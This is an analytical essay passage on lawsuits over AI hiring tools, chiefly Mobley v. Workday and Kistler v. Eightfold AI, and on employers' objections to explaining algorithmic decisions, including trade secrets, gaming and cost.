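In the best-known American case, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

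The plaintiffs now want to represent all affected applicants nationwide. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the court to break up the existing group of age-discrimination plaintiffs. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

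To belong to the age group, an applicant must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. This may be a good legal argument, but a rejected applicant normally cannot find out whether an employer had switched on a particular feature two years earlier. A simple notice at the time would have disclosed this to her and spared Workday the claims of people its AI never assessed.

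A lawsuit can reveal far more than a notice, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In *Mobley*, the documents could show how the features calculate a match, which employers used them, and how applicants of different ages and races fared. Courts can keep commercially sensitive evidence confidential, so the public might see little of what the plaintiffs' experts see. If the court rejects the class action and breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, applicants will have to sue individually, and few could pay an expert to analyse the data.

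*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is closer to a claim for an explanation. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether AI scoring tools are subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that regulates credit reports and background checks. The question was still open in October 2026.

If the act applies, an employer has to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. The vendor has to show her the information in its file on request and investigate any errors she reports. An applicant could then correct a mistake in her record while the job was still open. However, she might not learn how her score was produced, because the act does not require companies to include risk scores and similar predictions in the file they show her. Even if the plaintiffs win, they could therefore obtain something closer to a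 right to correct errors than a right to an explanation.

### What employers and vendors reply

Companies have serious objections to disclosure, including the risk to trade secrets. Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose their trade secrets and weaken the security of their platforms, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, which covers the rulings on data despite its title. The Amsterdam court rejected the argument. Eurofound interprets the ruling to mean that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decision. BDK Advokati reads it more narrowly, as finding that Uber had not shown a complete refusal to be proportionate and necessary. The narrower reading fits better with the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which lets courts weigh secrecy in each case.

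The objection that people will game the system is strongest for fraud detection. If drivers knew that the software flags detours of more than 12%, dishonest ones would take detours of 11%. But Uber could show a suspended driver which trips led to the suspension without revealing the threshold, and he could then point out, for example, that a road was closed.

In hiring, whether applicants can game a criterion they know about depends on the criterion. An applicant who learns that a certificate counts and earns one has not cheated, but if she learns that the software counts how often her CV mentions "leadership", she can paste the word in ten times. Secrecy is therefore most useful to employers with the weakest criteria, although some sound measures, such as skills tests, also work only if the answers stay secret.

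The cost of explanations is harder to assess, because the companies in these cases have said more about fines. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, most of which rent their tools. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's data and software. It would be cheaper for the vendor to document its model once than for hundreds of customers to try. Workday's point about configuration limits this solution, because a vendor cannot know how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. Applicants therefore need the vendor to explain the score and the employer to explain how the score was used.

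Publishing a poor impact ratio also carries a legal risk, because anyone who wants to sue the employer can use it as evidence. A competitor that declares itself exempt from the law publishes nothing and avoids this risk. Lawmakers could temporarily protect employers from lawsuits if the employers publish bad results and fix the tool, but Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered such protection. It would probably lead more employers to publish their audits, but applicants whom the tool had wrongly rejected in the meantime could lose their claim to compensation.
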